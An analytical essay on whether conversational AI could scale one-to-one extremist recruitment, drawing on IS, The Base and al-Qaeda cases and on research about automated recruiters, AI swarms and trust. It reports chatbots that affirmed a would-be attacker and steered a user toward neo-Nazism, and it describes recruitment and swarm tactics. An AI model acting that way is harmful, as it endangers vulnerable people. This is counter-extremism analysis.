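# Conversational AI and the Economics of One-to-One Extremist Recruitment

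## How extremists recruit one person at a time

Extremist recruitment means getting people to join a violent or extreme movement or act on its behalf. Groups publish magazines, videos and sermons for anyone who will look, but they also talk to possible recruits individually, which takes far more effort. Someone has to find each person, answer messages for weeks or months, judge whether the interest is sincere and suggest a way to act on it. The Islamic State (IS), the jihadist group that held territory in Syria and Iraq in the mid-2010s, put unusually large numbers of people onto this work, and much of it happened online, where it left records. Conversational AI, software that can keep up a fluent exchange with a user, might now do some of this work, though how much depends on what the human recruiters were doing.

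### Radicalisation, recruitment and incitement

Radicalisation is the process of coming to hold extremist beliefs, and it can happen without the person speaking to a member of a group. Recruitment means bringing a person to join, serve or act for an extremist group or cause, and it may begin with someone who already believes everything the group teaches. Incitement is urging a person to act alone, without admitting them to a group.

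Inciting someone to attack alone takes a group less work and exposes it to less risk than admitting a new member. A new member who learns names or turns up in the group's territory may be an informant, so somebody has to vet candidates for sincerity. A lone attacker learns very little about the group. Circumstantial evidence from 2015 suggests that IS recruiters who doubted a contact's sincerity sometimes recommended a solitary attack, which put less of their network at risk.

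Broadcast propaganda is material that a group publishes in the same form to many people, without replying to them individually. Anwar al-Awlaki, a preacher for al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, was its classic practitioner. *ISIL's Virtual Planners* (Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, 2017) cites a count of around 90 known extremists in the United States and Europe whom Awlaki's videos and writings influenced, some of them after a US airstrike killed him in 2011. Reaching one more viewer took him no extra money or effort. But he could only urge viewers to act and hope they did, whereas an IS member in a private chat can answer a supporter's doubts as they come up. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman think this contact may produce more recruits per person reached, though they give no measured rate for either method.

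J.M. Berger, an extremism researcher then at the Brookings Institution, made the same distinction for a US Senate committee. *Social Media* (Berger, 2015) separates IS's highly visible propaganda from the "smaller, individualized activities" that made up its recruitment. The group was big enough to maintain "a very high ratio of radicalizers to potential recruits", which most extremist groups cannot do.

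### From first contact to a call to act

Berger's *How terrorists recruit online (and how to stop it)* breaks IS's online recruitment method into five steps: discovery, building a small community around the target, isolating the target from other people, moving to private messages, and encouraging the target to act. The steps come from close observation of about 1,600 Twitter accounts in the summer of 2015, including those of IS supporters, recruiters and the ordinary users they followed and talked to.

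The case of "Alex", a 23-year-old Sunday-school teacher in rural Washington state, shows the steps of recruitment in order. Her family shared her emails, Skype chats and private messages with New York Times reporters, whose account the Taipei Times (2015) also carried.

Either the recruiter or the recruit can make first contact. Recruiters watched online communities where they expected sympathy, and they also made themselves easy for curious people to find. Many people, perhaps most, first hear of IS from ordinary news coverage and then go looking. Alex, for example, saw a CNN alert in August 2014 about the beheading of the journalist James Foley and went to Twitter to find people who agreed with the killing and understand why. They answered politely and asked about her family.

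Then a small community forms around the target. Active recruiters often published 50 or 60 posts a day, and a few passed 250 on some days, so a target could find somebody to talk to at any hour. Exchanges that got beyond first contact typically included at least one person with formal ties to IS, and often four or five. Several dozen accounts spent thousands of hours on Alex over more than six months. The World (2015), in an interview with the reporter on the story, reports that she spent seven hours a day talking with them, from three in the afternoon until about ten at night.

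Isolation means drawing the target away from family, friends and local congregations. When Alex told her main contact, a man who called himself Faisal, that she had found a mosque 8 kilometres from home, he became cold and encouraged her to keep to the Muslims she knew online. The conversation also moves to private channels, where researchers can see little of what happens. Many of the supporters who eventually acted had made that move, but so had others who never did.

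Finally, recruiters work out what the target is most likely to do and press for it. IS generally preferred that people travel to its territory, and supporters promoted attacks at home to those who could not go. Specific instructions were rare in the 2015 material, and most of the urging was general. In February 2015 Faisal suggested that Alex come to Austria to meet a man he had in mind as her husband, and offered to pay for the tickets. Her grandmother confronted him over Skype in late March. He promised to leave Alex alone, but they were still exchanging messages months later.

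Most targets probably got less attention than this. Newspapers pick striking cases, and IS had a limited number of people to do this work. At least 40,000 Twitter accounts actively supported the group in 2015, but perhaps 2,000 of them posted mainly in English, and the supporters known to be trying to recruit Americans numbered in the dozens.

### The roles a recruiter fills

"Recruiter" here means anyone who contacts, befriends, persuades or vets possible recruits individually. The term covers several jobs. A finder spots candidates or is easy for candidates to find. A friend gives them time and attention. An authority tells them what the faith or ideology requires. A vetter looks for informants and time-wasters, and a planner handles practical matters such as travel, money and introductions.

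Faisal was Alex's friend, teacher and planner. He told her that the first two people to read her declaration of faith on Twitter would count as its witnesses. Others in the circle did the vetting. When an IS supporter accused her of being a spy, her new friends started blocking her, and Faisal had to intercede.

Virtual entrepreneurs, group members who guide distant supporters through private online messages, were more directly involved in violence. The main team targeting the United States consisted of around a dozen English-speaking IS members in Raqqa, Syria, whom the FBI nicknamed "the Legion". The best known was Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker. By March 2017, virtual entrepreneurs were known to have played a part in 14 US cases involving 19 people. Eight of these cases were among the 38 IS-inspired plots and attacks in the country over the previous three years, and six of the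 eight were in 2015. The other six cases involved activities such as arranging travel to join the group. *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning* (Dass, 2024) cites a study that found a higher share in Europe, with online instruction from IS networks in at least 16 of 38 plots between January 2014 and October 2016. The true counts for both regions may be higher, because investigators often could not read encrypted messages.

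Hussain persuaded and advised supporters as well as planning attacks. One Ohio supporter first wanted to go to Syria, but Hussain helped turn him towards an attack at home and laid out a plan for it. A New Yorker asked him whether a friend's proposed suicide attack on police was religiously permissible, and Hussain, a hacker by background, gave the sort of ruling that supporters had once sought from clerics. One of the two gunmen who attacked a Muhammad cartoon contest in Garland, Texas, in May 2015 had earlier asked online contacts to get his dreams interpreted. On the day of the attack, according to the FBI's director, one gunman exchanged 109 encrypted messages with a terrorist overseas.

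Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, who worked alongside the Legion, told a New York supporter who hoped to join IS in Libya that he must first prove himself with an attack in the United States. This demand served as both vetting and incitement. Al-Sudani also had $700 sent to a man in Virginia and introduced him to another American contact, who was in fact an FBI informant.

IS's virtual planners could not easily stand in for one another. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman report that IS assigned them to regions by nationality and language, which let them draw on contacts they already had at home. A French speaker with friends in French militant circles would have been of little use in Jakarta. Much of the work in a region could therefore depend on one person.

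Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian with little schooling, left for Syria with his wife in January 2015 and became his country's most prominent IS recruiter, working from a computer in Raqqa between turns of guard duty. Gunaratna (2017), in *The Life and Death of Wanndy, Malaysia’s Top IS Recruiter*, repeats a report that linked him to at least a third of the 260 people Malaysia arrested for IS links between 2013 and 2016, or about 87 people. From 2016, police arrested an average of one person linked to him every week. A link does not necessarily mean that he recruited the person, and some of the 87 may already have been persuaded when they came to him.

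Wanndy's manner was part of how he recruited. *After Muhammad Wanndy* (2017), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, describes him as warm and friendly with supporters and aggressive with everyone else, and says he posted family photographs among his threats. He ran group chats as well as private ones, so he could reach many readers at once and they could still reply.

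It is less clear whether Wanndy was a religious authority. Yeo (2026), in *When AI Agents Recruit*, writes that he presented himself as one, while an issue of RSIS's *Counter Terrorist Trends and Analysis* (2016) on the region's leading militants classed him with the tacticians rather than the spiritual leaders. Both can be true, because his standing owed more to where he was than to what he had studied. An IS-linked group in Malaysia invited him in because it thought his presence would make its fundraising more credible, but he later fell out with its leader because he wanted to attack targets at home. Police blamed him and his recruits for a grenade attack that injured eight people at a nightclub near Kuala Lumpur in June 2016. A drone strike killed him on 29 April 2017.

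Malaysian police estimated that 98% of the country's terrorist supporters and members had joined through the internet. El-Muhammady and Wan Daud (2021) start from this figure in *Radicalisation and paramilitary culture*, their study of Wanndy's chat groups. The figure combines supporters with members, and it does not separate people whom a recruiter persuaded from people who watched videos and then looked for others who shared their views.

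### A far-right group that mostly vetted

The Base, a neo-Nazi group that an American, Rinaldo Nazzaro, founded in 2018, interviewed applicants one at a time. The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a US civil rights organisation, obtained 83 hours of secretly recorded calls with about 100 men who applied to join, and released a podcast on them in 2020. BBC's *Neo-Nazi militant group grooms teenagers* describes the pattern of the calls. Nazzaro asked each applicant about his background, his route into the movement and his experience with weapons, and then a panel of senior members asked their own questions. After the applicant left the call, they discussed him and then arranged to vet him in person.

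The finder had little to do, since the men applied and propaganda had done most of the persuading. One of the podcast's producers at the SPLC slightly overstated this in saying, "What's happening in these conversations isn't conversion." The BBC also reports an older member speaking of "shaping" the beliefs of a 17-year-old, whom Nazzaro thought still needed some ideological work. But most of the effort went into vetting, which failed at least once, when a reporter got inside the group.

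The online network 764 follows a different pattern. Its members groom and coerce minors, and they display extremist symbols but have little settled doctrine. CNA's *764 and the Com* (2026) describes the case of a 17-year-old in Connecticut. A groomer contacted her on the gaming platform Roblox, persuaded her that his interest was romantic, moved her to the chat service Discord and quickly began pressuring her. The early steps resemble Berger's, including the move to a private channel, but the groomer builds the friendship in order to blackmail the victim. People who want to enter the network's inner groups have to commit and record crimes. This tests them while taking up almost none of the members' time, and it gives the group a hold over them afterwards.

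### Which roles a machine could fill

A chatbot is a program that answers a user's messages in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. A persona bot converses as a particular person, real or invented, such as a dead preacher. A companion chatbot is a commercial product designed to act as a friend or partner. All of these normally respond only when someone writes to them. An AI agent can also initiate actions, planning and carrying out tasks with digital tools, which could include running a social media account.

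| Role | Systems that could fill it in principle | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | AI agent | Setting the aim |
| Friend | Companion chatbot, persona bot | Possibly nothing |
| Authority | Persona bot | Earning the standing that the bot borrows |
| Vetter | Chatbot or AI agent, for the interview | Meeting the candidate |
| Planner | AI agent, for messages and introductions | Money, and trusted contacts on the spot |

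The table shows what the software can do in principle, but a candidate who discovers that the friend or the preacher is a machine may leave. Yeo, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, is most worried about agents. Personal recruiting of Wanndy's kind is "labour-intensive and difficult to replicate at scale", but an agent could find people, write to them from invented accounts and keep the conversations going while the human recruiter worked on strategy. Yeo expects agents to change how many people a recruiter could reach more than the process of radicalisation itself. Credible first contact is still unsolved, since it requires working accounts on the platforms where the targets are.

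### Is human labour the binding constraint?

A binding constraint is the step that limits the number of recruits, so easing any other step adds few or none. For example, a group that can befriend 100 people a month but vet only five can admit at most five a month. Software that let it befriend 10,000 would not raise that limit.

Alex's case suggests that labour limits one-to-one recruitment. Her online circle spent at least two thousand hours, about a full working year for one employee, on a woman who had still not left home when her story came out. According to Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman, Indian intelligence officials believed that one IS planner was in touch with over 800 people. If he had written messages for twelve hours a day, he would have had less than a minute a day for each of them, so he must have neglected nearly all of them or had help.

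By contrast, each applicant to The Base took a tiny fraction of the work that went into Alex. The group's 83 hours of recordings come to about 50 minutes per applicant, or five hours of work even with six members on every call. The Base needed to know whom it was talking to, and automating the calls would have saved it very little work.

Airstrikes killed three of the virtual entrepreneurs, Hussain and two other members of the Legion, in 2015 and 2016. Dass counts 57 IS plots directed online between 2014 and 2020 and finds that their number dropped sharply after 2016, as one would expect if the number of plots had depended on a few skilled people. But the group was also losing ground and much of its glamour in those years, which Dass offers as a second explanation. And 89% of the plots failed anyway, which more conversation would not obviously have changed. Supporters also listened to Hussain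 partly because he was in Raqqa, so a replacement with as much free time but living elsewhere might have found fewer people willing to write back. The evidence therefore leaves open whether IS was short of people to do the talking or of people whom a stranger had reason to trust.

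## The view that AI removes the shortage of recruiters

Several researchers and officials think that one-to-one recruitment has always been limited by a shortage of recruiters. They argue that individual attention wins recruits whom a video would not, but that groups give little of it because every conversation takes up somebody's time. Language models can now hold these conversations at any hour and in most of the languages a group might need.

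The argument is strongest for small groups, which cannot match the staffing that Berger saw in IS. A neo-Nazi with a day job and two friends to help him could not have given even one person the attention that Alex got. Yet the far right has also recruited through personal relationships. *When AI Agents Recruit* gives the example of Tom Metzger, an American neo-Nazi who drew in young men this way in the mid-1970s. Software that could hold the conversations would give someone like Metzger the equivalent of IS's staff, even if it added little to IS itself.

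The work of a few translators has also mattered a great deal to extremist recruitment. Aman Abdurrahman, the founder of a pro-IS group in Indonesia, made his name in the early 2010s by translating jihadist works from Arabic while in prison. Yeo credits these translations with inspiring many Indonesian radicals to pledge allegiance to IS. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, lets a group do without such a translator. A pro-IS media outlet appears to have used AI in 2023 to transcribe and translate the announcement of a new IS leader. That was broadcast propaganda, though, not one-to-one recruitment. Translating the texts also made Aman an authority, which machine translation would not have done.

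### Yeo's automated recruiter

Yeo calls the system he fears an "agentic proselytiser". An operator would give it an aim, and it would divide the work among sub-agents. These would look for people who seemed vulnerable, write to them under invented identities and draw those who responded into private communities. The system would also retain the context of each exchange, as a human friend does.

Yeo thinks most of the necessary capabilities already exist. He says current agents can break up a complicated task and coordinate the helpers, and he takes it as shown that current models can persuade. He thinks they still can't make credible first contact, which would require them to open and run sock puppets (accounts that pass for a real person's) without help. His main proposal is therefore to prohibit AI agents from approaching people unasked.

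Yeo is somewhat inconsistent about how close such a system is. Early in the article he writes that its use by lone actors is "no longer merely a theoretical possibility", but in the conclusion he still describes what it would take to make the system feasible. The conclusion fits his evidence better, since he reports no organised use of chatbots for radicalisation.

First contact may be a smaller obstacle than he supposes. Alex went looking for IS supporters herself. A bot would still need one convincing account, but it could then answer everyone who contacted it without sending cold messages, which are probably the hardest to make credible.

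Yeo expects that once an agent handles the messages, the human recruiter will move from "routine execution" to "higher-level strategic planning". Wanndy messaged his supporters himself between turns of guard duty. A successor with agents would choose the campaign's audience and decide when to change its message, but leave the conversations to software. If this worked, a recruiter would no longer need Wanndy's warmth or even his knowledge of Malay, so more people could do the job.

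*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of political manipulation with Mali and Ethiopia as its cases, makes a similar forecast but gives people a larger role. It predicts that the most likely near-term threat combines the scale of AI with human cultural knowledge, credibility and judgement. A manager who never meets the target could supply the knowledge and judgement, but it is harder to see how they could supply the credibility.

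### Finding people and talking to them

Alistair Millar, who heads the Fourth Freedom Forum, a policy organisation, writes in *The Challenge and the Potential Promise of AI* (2026) that IS recruiters "pioneered a labor-intensive version" of what machine learning now does. They searched social media for isolated young men with grievances, then talked to each of them in a way designed to exploit his weaknesses. Extremists today could use advertisers' tools to pick out users whose behaviour suggests loneliness, money trouble or a wish to belong, and send them material to match.

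The comparison only partly holds, because IS's recruiters found people and talked to them, whereas Millar's modern equivalent finds people and sends them content. Alex's circle spent its thousands of hours talking to her after she had found them herself, so better searching would have saved them very little time. Millar also describes what profiling would allow but gives no case of an extremist group doing it. The current activity he reports is broadcast propaganda, such as AI-generated posts that researchers found on dozens of platforms, each version adapted to its audience.

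Jonathan Hall wrote *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025) as the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who reports to Parliament on how the terrorism laws are working. He considers seven ways terrorists might exploit generative AI and calls radicalisation by chatbot the most difficult of them. Chatbots are "patient, always available, persuasive, friendly, suggestive", he writes, and talking to one can feel like talking to a friend or a mentor. One program could therefore play two of the recruiter's roles, the friend and the authority.

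Hall also reports a theory that chatbots could question large numbers of people, gauge their mood and refer the suitable ones to human recruiters. Software would choose the prospects and people would still persuade them, roughly the reverse of what Yeo expects. This could still help recruiters a great deal. If software had reliably picked out the 20 most promising of the IS planner's 800 contacts, he could have given each one 36 minutes of his twelve-hour day. His time would still have limited the number of recruits, but he would have spent less of it on poor prospects.

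Hall said he had not seen any of this. He knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation, and he left AI agents out of the report. His main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Chail had told a companion chatbot what he intended and it had answered approvingly, but no recruiter was behind it. In a newspaper article at the start of 2024, Hall had called for new laws against radicalising chatbots, as the Irish Examiner reported in *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*. By 2025 he saw little evidence of an existing problem for such laws to solve, though he still thought a new offence was worth considering as a precaution.

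Hall's own observation that a chatbot's output depends overwhelmingly on what the user asks, even if its maker has trained it to sympathise with terrorists, counts against the idea of a chatbot as recruiter. He points out that an Osama bin Laden character will supply a recipe for lemon sponge on request. A human recruiter can take the initiative, as Faisal did when he raised the idea of a husband in Austria before Alex asked.

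Some chatbots do lead the conversation, however. In *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, Allen (2025) describes talking to characters on Character.ai, where users create AI personas for others to chat with. One, modelled on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola, steered him towards its ideology and suggested he start with an existing neo-Nazi group in Australia. Allen found no evidence that a real extremist had made the character, and he had to open it himself.

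Allen is also unconvinced by Hall's suggestion that the popularity of sex chatbots is a warning of terrorist ones to come. He thinks the chatbots that criminals have already built for fraud and hacking are a better precedent, because they show people with bad intentions making their own. Even so, in December 2025 he judged terrorist chatbots "more a spectre than a reality".

### Bots in place of a group

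The circle around Faisal put in most of the hours spent on Alex. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst, Obaidi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how AI might replace the circle as well as the recruiter. This review of existing research by psychologists, media researchers and computer scientists divides the path to extremist violence into four stages. People may move back and forth between the stages, stall, or leave at any of them.

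The first stage is exposure. A person comes across extreme material, or something close to it, often because a recommendation algorithm favours threatening and infuriating posts, which hold attention. Repetition makes the claims familiar, and people tend to believe familiar claims. The psychology is well supported, but researchers disagree about whether algorithms push ordinary users towards extremes. One experiment found that YouTube's recommendations did not do so on average.

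In the second stage, reinforcement, the person settles among people who agree and hears less from those who disagree. An internal Facebook analysis from 2016 found that the company's recommendations led to 64% of all joins to extremist groups. Kunst and colleagues acknowledge that some of those users might have found the groups anyway.

Group integration comes next, when membership becomes part of the person's identity and a threat to the group feels like a personal attack. A few people then turn to violence, usually after a trigger such as an attack on their own side or a direct call to act.

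Kunst and colleagues give human recruiters a small part in this scheme, mentioning them mainly to say that they "could only groom a finite number of individuals simultaneously". Milan Obaidi, a co-author, says in the University of Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (2026) that AI could amplify processes "previously limited by human labour".

The review calls the replacement for the single recruiter "industrialized intimacy", in which one operator uses software to maintain thousands of personal relationships at once. The precedent is the romance scam, in which criminal syndicates now use language models to conduct the long courtship before asking for money. Research on these scams suggests that victims often trust the AI more than a human operator.

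The replacement for the group is a swarm, a large number of AI-run accounts that coordinate with one another. Early on, swarms could like and repost material so that more people see it, and later they could make a fringe opinion look like the majority view. At the group integration stage, they could pose as fellow members, forming what Kunst and colleagues call a "synthetic group" around someone who has no human comrades.

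*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) applies the same idea to politics, where "a chorus of seemingly independent voices" creates the impression of agreement. Older bot networks could only repeat a message, but swarms can adapt their posts to the context and to how people respond.

One operator with a swarm of bots could in principle have staged Alex's whole circle. The bots would also have caused less trouble than the real members, since none would have accused her of being a spy unless the operator wanted that. Kunst and colleagues think this lack of conflict is itself dangerous. Human groups demand compromise, and a human accomplice may get frightened or have moral doubts, whereas a companion chatbot can go on agreeing indefinitely. If they are right, replacing people with bots saves labour but also removes a restraint on violence.

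The paper acknowledges how much of this is conjecture. It treats the persuasive abilities of language models and the tendency of chatbots to affirm their users as well established. It describes swarms that create a false consensus as technically possible but not yet directly tested, and it infers the case for automated recruitment from romance scams. That inference is loose, because a scammer needs the victim to trust one person for long enough to send money, while a recruiter needs the target to adopt a cause and perhaps take serious risks for it.

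Kunst and colleagues also respond to studies that find algorithms have little effect on the average user. They argue that violent extremists are so rare that a technology could find and influence many of them without shifting the average. Searching for such people used to be too expensive, they say, and AI now makes it cheap. The point about averages is fair, but it makes the claim hard to check, because surveys of ordinary users would look the same whether it was true or false. The evidence has to come from studies of people who did become extremists.

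### What would have to be true

The view depends on several claims about the world, and evidence could count against any of them:

- Individual contact brings in people who would not have joined or acted after seeing propaganda alone.
- Recruiters have had to neglect promising people for lack of time.
- People will confide in an AI system for weeks or months when the subject is extremism, and enough of them will carry on if they begin to suspect what it is.
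- Extremists can get capable models to do the work, in spite of developers' restrictions, for less effort than the conversations would have taken.
- Accounts that software runs can stay on the platforms for long enough to build a relationship.
- Groups are willing to let software speak for them. Hall expects that some organisations, because they prize authentic messages from revered leaders, may avoid machine-generated text.
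- The steps that follow the conversation, above all vetting, can handle the extra candidates.

The last of these matters only to a group that admits members, so the view could be right about incitement and wrong about recruitment.

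## The view that trust limits recruitment, not labour

A clandestine group can have plenty of willing candidates and still be unable to admit them, because any one of them could be an informant or a police officer and expose everyone he meets. *The recruiter's dilemma* (Hegghammer, 2013) treats this problem as central to terrorist recruitment. If that danger is what keeps groups small, software that supplied more conversation would bring them few new members. Hegghammer wrote before chatbots could hold such conversations, so applying his argument to AI extends it.

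### The trust game

Hegghammer describes recruitment as a trust game, in which one person has to decide whether to rely on another without knowing what the other is really like. The recruiter wants someone loyal, careful and willing to fight, but he can't see these qualities directly. He has to judge from signs that tend to go with them, and spies and thrill-seekers can copy those signs.

A recruiter might turn away people who are probably sincere because one informant can get dozens of members arrested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere recruit brings the group a benefit of 1 and an informant does it 50 in harm. If p is the chance that a candidate is an informant, admitting him benefits the group on average only when 1 − p is greater than 50p, which means p must be below 1 in 51, or about 2%. If 5 in every 100 applicants are informants and the group cannot tell which, it does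 best to refuse all 100, although 95 are sincere. Having 10,000 applicants in the same proportions would not help.

The group needs a way to lower p before it can admit anyone. A costly signal is a sign of sincerity that a sincere person is willing to give but an impostor would find too costly to fake. Say that a place in the group is worth 10 to a sincere candidate and 6 to the police force that employs an informant. Typing a declaration of loyalty takes almost no effort, so both will do it and the recruiter learns nothing. A year at a foreign war might cost 7, which is worthwhile for the sincere candidate but not for the police. A battle wound from Afghanistan, in Hegghammer's example, is therefore better evidence of sincerity than praise for Osama bin Laden.

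Real signals are imperfect. If half of the 95 sincere applicants had been to the war, and one informant in ten could pass as a veteran, informants would make up about 1% of the apparent veterans. The group could then accept the risk of admitting the apparent veterans, but it would turn away the other half of its sincere applicants.

Messages alone cannot distinguish sincere candidates from impostors, because both can type the same sentences with equal ease. As Hegghammer puts it, "talk is cheap and cyber-talk is cheaper". Chatbots make this even easier for both sides, since software that can write a recruiter's messages can also write an impostor's replies.

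Hegghammer also thinks persuasion matters little to terrorist recruiters, because "a recruit who needs a lot of persuasion is by definition untrustworthy". The labour view assumes nearly the opposite, since persuading people is much of what it expects chatbots to do. But Hegghammer's rule is too strong for IS, whose supporters spent months on Alex and evidently thought a slow convert was worth having.

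### How al-Qaeda recruited in Saudi Arabia

Hegghammer applied the idea to al-Qaeda's Saudi branch, which operated from 2002 to 2006. He went through everything it had published, including 52 magazine issues and 18 films, as well as Saudi media interviews with captured members. He used these to compile notes on 260 people, with fuller information on 69 of the best known.

The group ran a website, its members posted on radical forums, and its magazines printed the editors' email addresses and invited contributions. Yet Hegghammer found no account of anyone joining online. The leaders apologised for being unable to accept the offers people sent in, and encouraged them to form their own cells. Fear of police surveillance doesn't explain this well, because the group kept using the internet heavily for other purposes.

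Recruiters also largely gave up on mosques. One of the group's ideologues toured the smaller mosques of Riyadh in the summer and early autumn of 2002, giving fiery speeches, but stricter policing stopped this after October. Most first meetings seem to have happened in private homes, at social evenings among veterans of foreign wars, and at private lectures by radical preachers. Newcomers needed a connection to get in, and an impostor would have been outnumbered if discovered.

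The recruiters preferred veterans of the wars in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Chechnya and elsewhere. At least 38 of the 69 core members, or 55%, had such experience. To get it, volunteers typically spent their savings, left their jobs and families, and risked injury abroad and arrest at home. Hegghammer thinks recruiters checked a man's story by getting him to talk about the front, because someone who had never been there would struggle to keep his account consistent. A candidate without a war record could still get in if a veteran vouched for him.

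This checking took very little labour, just an evening or two of conversation that a chatbot could conceivably have managed. The candidate had already done the hard part by going to war months or years earlier, and a chatbot couldn't have given him that record. The next stage took longer. Before the group trusted new men with operations, it asked them to do things that would get them into trouble with the police, and then to live full-time in its camps and safe houses.

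The evidence is indirect, since no Saudi recruiter left an account of how he chose. Hegghammer infers the preference for veterans partly from how many members were veterans, but veterans may have been keener to join than other Saudis. He notes that most veterans had no interest in fighting inside Saudi Arabia, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The lack of online recruits is stronger evidence for his view, because the leaders said they were turning people down.

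### Other groups that screen volunteers

Hegghammer took part of his framework from the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, who studied rebel armies. Weinstein argued that groups that pay their fighters attract opportunists, so they collect information about volunteers, ask members to vouch for them and require sacrifices to join. Hegghammer added the problem of spies, which he thinks is worse for terrorists than for rebels because terrorists usually face a stronger enemy. He also cites Christine Fair's finding that Pakistani jihadist groups avoided students from religious schools because they valued a recruit's quality over his piety.

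Danger can screen out some recruits without any effort by the group. Kolby Hanson's *Good Times and Bad Apples* reports a survey of nearly 400 likely rebel recruits in Northeast India, which tested what would make them more likely to join. Young men from ethnic volunteer organisations were willing to join even during open conflict. Those the survey team met elsewhere, such as in tea shops, would join only when it required few sacrifices, as during a truce. In Nagaland, where the government has kept up a long truce, rebel groups gained money and recruits but lost discipline and split into factions.

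A group that used chatbots to make joining easy might get half-hearted recruits too. The comparison is imperfect, because a friendly chatbot would not make life after joining any safer, and some of these recruits would drop out when they saw the risks. But by then the group would have spent time on them, and they would know something about the group.

Some groups have had more applicants than places. Marc Sageman, who studied al-Qaeda's early networks, compared joining them to applying to a college that rejects most candidates. In May 2004 the leader of the Saudi branch wrote that he had received many messages from people longing to join. The Base, the American neo-Nazi group, spent its interviews vetting applicants who had mostly persuaded themselves. More persuasion would have helped these groups little. But al-Qaeda was famous, and a small, unknown group may have no applicants. It would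 have to find and persuade people before it could vet them, so labour may still limit its recruitment.

### Informants in American cases

Recruiters have good reason to worry about informants. *Islamic State in America* (2020), from George Washington University's Program on Extremism, counts 208 people charged in the US with IS-related offences between March 2014 and June 2020. Informants or undercover agents took part in the operations that led to 58% of the arrests, or about 120. The figure covers only people who were caught, so it doesn't show what share of IS supporters' online contacts were informants or agents.

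The IS planner Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani told Emanuel Lutchman, a supporter from Rochester, New York, to prove himself with an attack. Seamus Hughes and Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens describe the case from court records in a 2017 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. Lutchman found al-Sudani's contact details in a document IS had put online, and they began to correspond in December 2015. Al-Sudani promised to vouch for him with IS in Libya once he had carried out the attack. Lutchman planned it for New Year's Eve with three accomplices, all working for the FBI. Agents arrested him on 30 December. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Sentenced to 20 Years* reports that his sentence also included 50 years of supervised release.

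The man in Virginia to whom al-Sudani had money sent was Mohamed Jalloh, a former member of the state's National Guard. Jalloh had taken risks for the cause, travelling to West Africa in 2015 and meeting an IS facilitator in Nigeria. In 2016 al-Sudani introduced him to a man who was supposed to plan an attack with him but was an FBI informant, and Jalloh was arrested in July.

These cases differ somewhat from those Hegghammer had in mind, in which the recruiter fears a false candidate. Lutchman and Jalloh were both sincere, and the informants were Lutchman's supposed friends and, in Jalloh's case, someone al-Sudani trusted. More time for conversation wouldn't have helped al-Sudani, because he would have had more supporters to introduce to the same informant.

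### Whether the recruit trusts the recruiter

The candidate also has to decide whom to trust, and a mistake can mean decades in prison. *Interpersonal Trust on Jihadi Internet Forums*, a later study by Hegghammer, covers Arabic-language discussion forums between 2006 and 2011. Distrust was high and direct recruitment was rare, and trust fell further as policing increased. People still used the forums in 2014, mainly to share propaganda and argue about ideology.

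In a talk at Yale reported by the Yale Daily News, Hegghammer said distrust had grown "to the point of paranoia" in the late 2000s. Government agents posing as jihadists had drawn forum users into plots that ended in their arrest. One listener, Christopher Sullivan, suggested comparing jihadist forums with other kinds to see whether the distrust comes from surveillance or from talking online at all. If surveillance causes most of it, a recruiting chatbot would face much less distrust in countries with little surveillance. Another Yale scholar, Stathis Kalyvas, replied that the internet could still be important for first contact, even if people need to meet before they trust each other.

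A candidate who knows about chatbots has a further reason for doubt, since the sympathetic stranger may be a machine. Some trust did survive on the forums, thanks to reputations and to a few signs that were credible because a person had to spend time producing them. An AI agent that can run an account for months would make those signs nearly useless.

A recruiter's attention may lose value in the same way. Alex could reasonably assume that people who gave her so many hours cared about her or at least about their cause. Once targets learn that software can supply those hours for almost nothing, the hours are weak evidence of either. Automating the friendship could then make it less persuasive. The effect depends on how many targets suspect they are talking to a machine, and on how many of those mind.

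Some targets don't carefully check who they are dealing with. In a 2015 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, Berger mentions an American impostor who posed convincingly as an IS supporter on Twitter. Two days before the shooting at a cartoon contest in Garland, Texas, he publicly urged Muslims there to attack the event. Berger doesn't show that the gunmen acted on the impostor's message. But the man passed for a supporter without any standing in IS, so a bot might do the same.

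Passing as a fellow supporter is easier than passing as someone who can approve an attack or arrange a journey. IS's virtual entrepreneurs had that authority partly because they were in jihadist territory. Both a bot and a police officer could falsely claim to be writing from there.

### Why incitement needs less trust

This argument applies mostly to groups that admit members. If a recruiter only urges people to attack alone, an informant among them can do the group very little harm. In the earlier arithmetic, the loss from a false candidate then falls from 50 towards zero, so the recruiter gains by encouraging everybody, sincere or not.

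The Saudi branch acted as if it had made this calculation. It refused people who offered to join online, but told them they needed nobody's permission to act. One man grew so frustrated at failing to find collaborators that he carried out an attack alone. The case that best supports the trust view therefore also shows how a group can get violence from people it does not trust enough to admit.

IS supporters reacted similarly about ten years later. Berger describes people with fairly new accounts who immediately asked for private contact. This often made the supporters suspicious, but they frequently agreed anyway. Recruiters' apparent habit of steering contacts they doubted towards solitary attacks is consistent with the same suspicion. The false candidates they had to watch for included reporters posing as jihadists.

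Al-Sudani's demand that Lutchman prove himself fits this pattern. The attack would have been a very hard signal for an informant to fake, since no police force would let him kill people to protect his cover. If Lutchman had been an informant, al-Sudani would have lost a few messages and revealed contact details that were already public.

A chatbot used for incitement would not need to vet its users, because talking to a police officer would not expose any of the group's members. A user might still confide in an informant, as Lutchman did, and be arrested, but that would do the group little harm.

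Vetting matters least in the kind of plot that some recent cases involve. The Washington Institute, a US think tank that maps IS activity, reported in 2026 that the group's cases in Western countries increasingly involved younger people and online activity. Cases involving minors almost always concerned plots against targets at home rather than travel to fight abroad. This doesn't show that anyone incited these minors, but few of them would have had to pass a group's checks.

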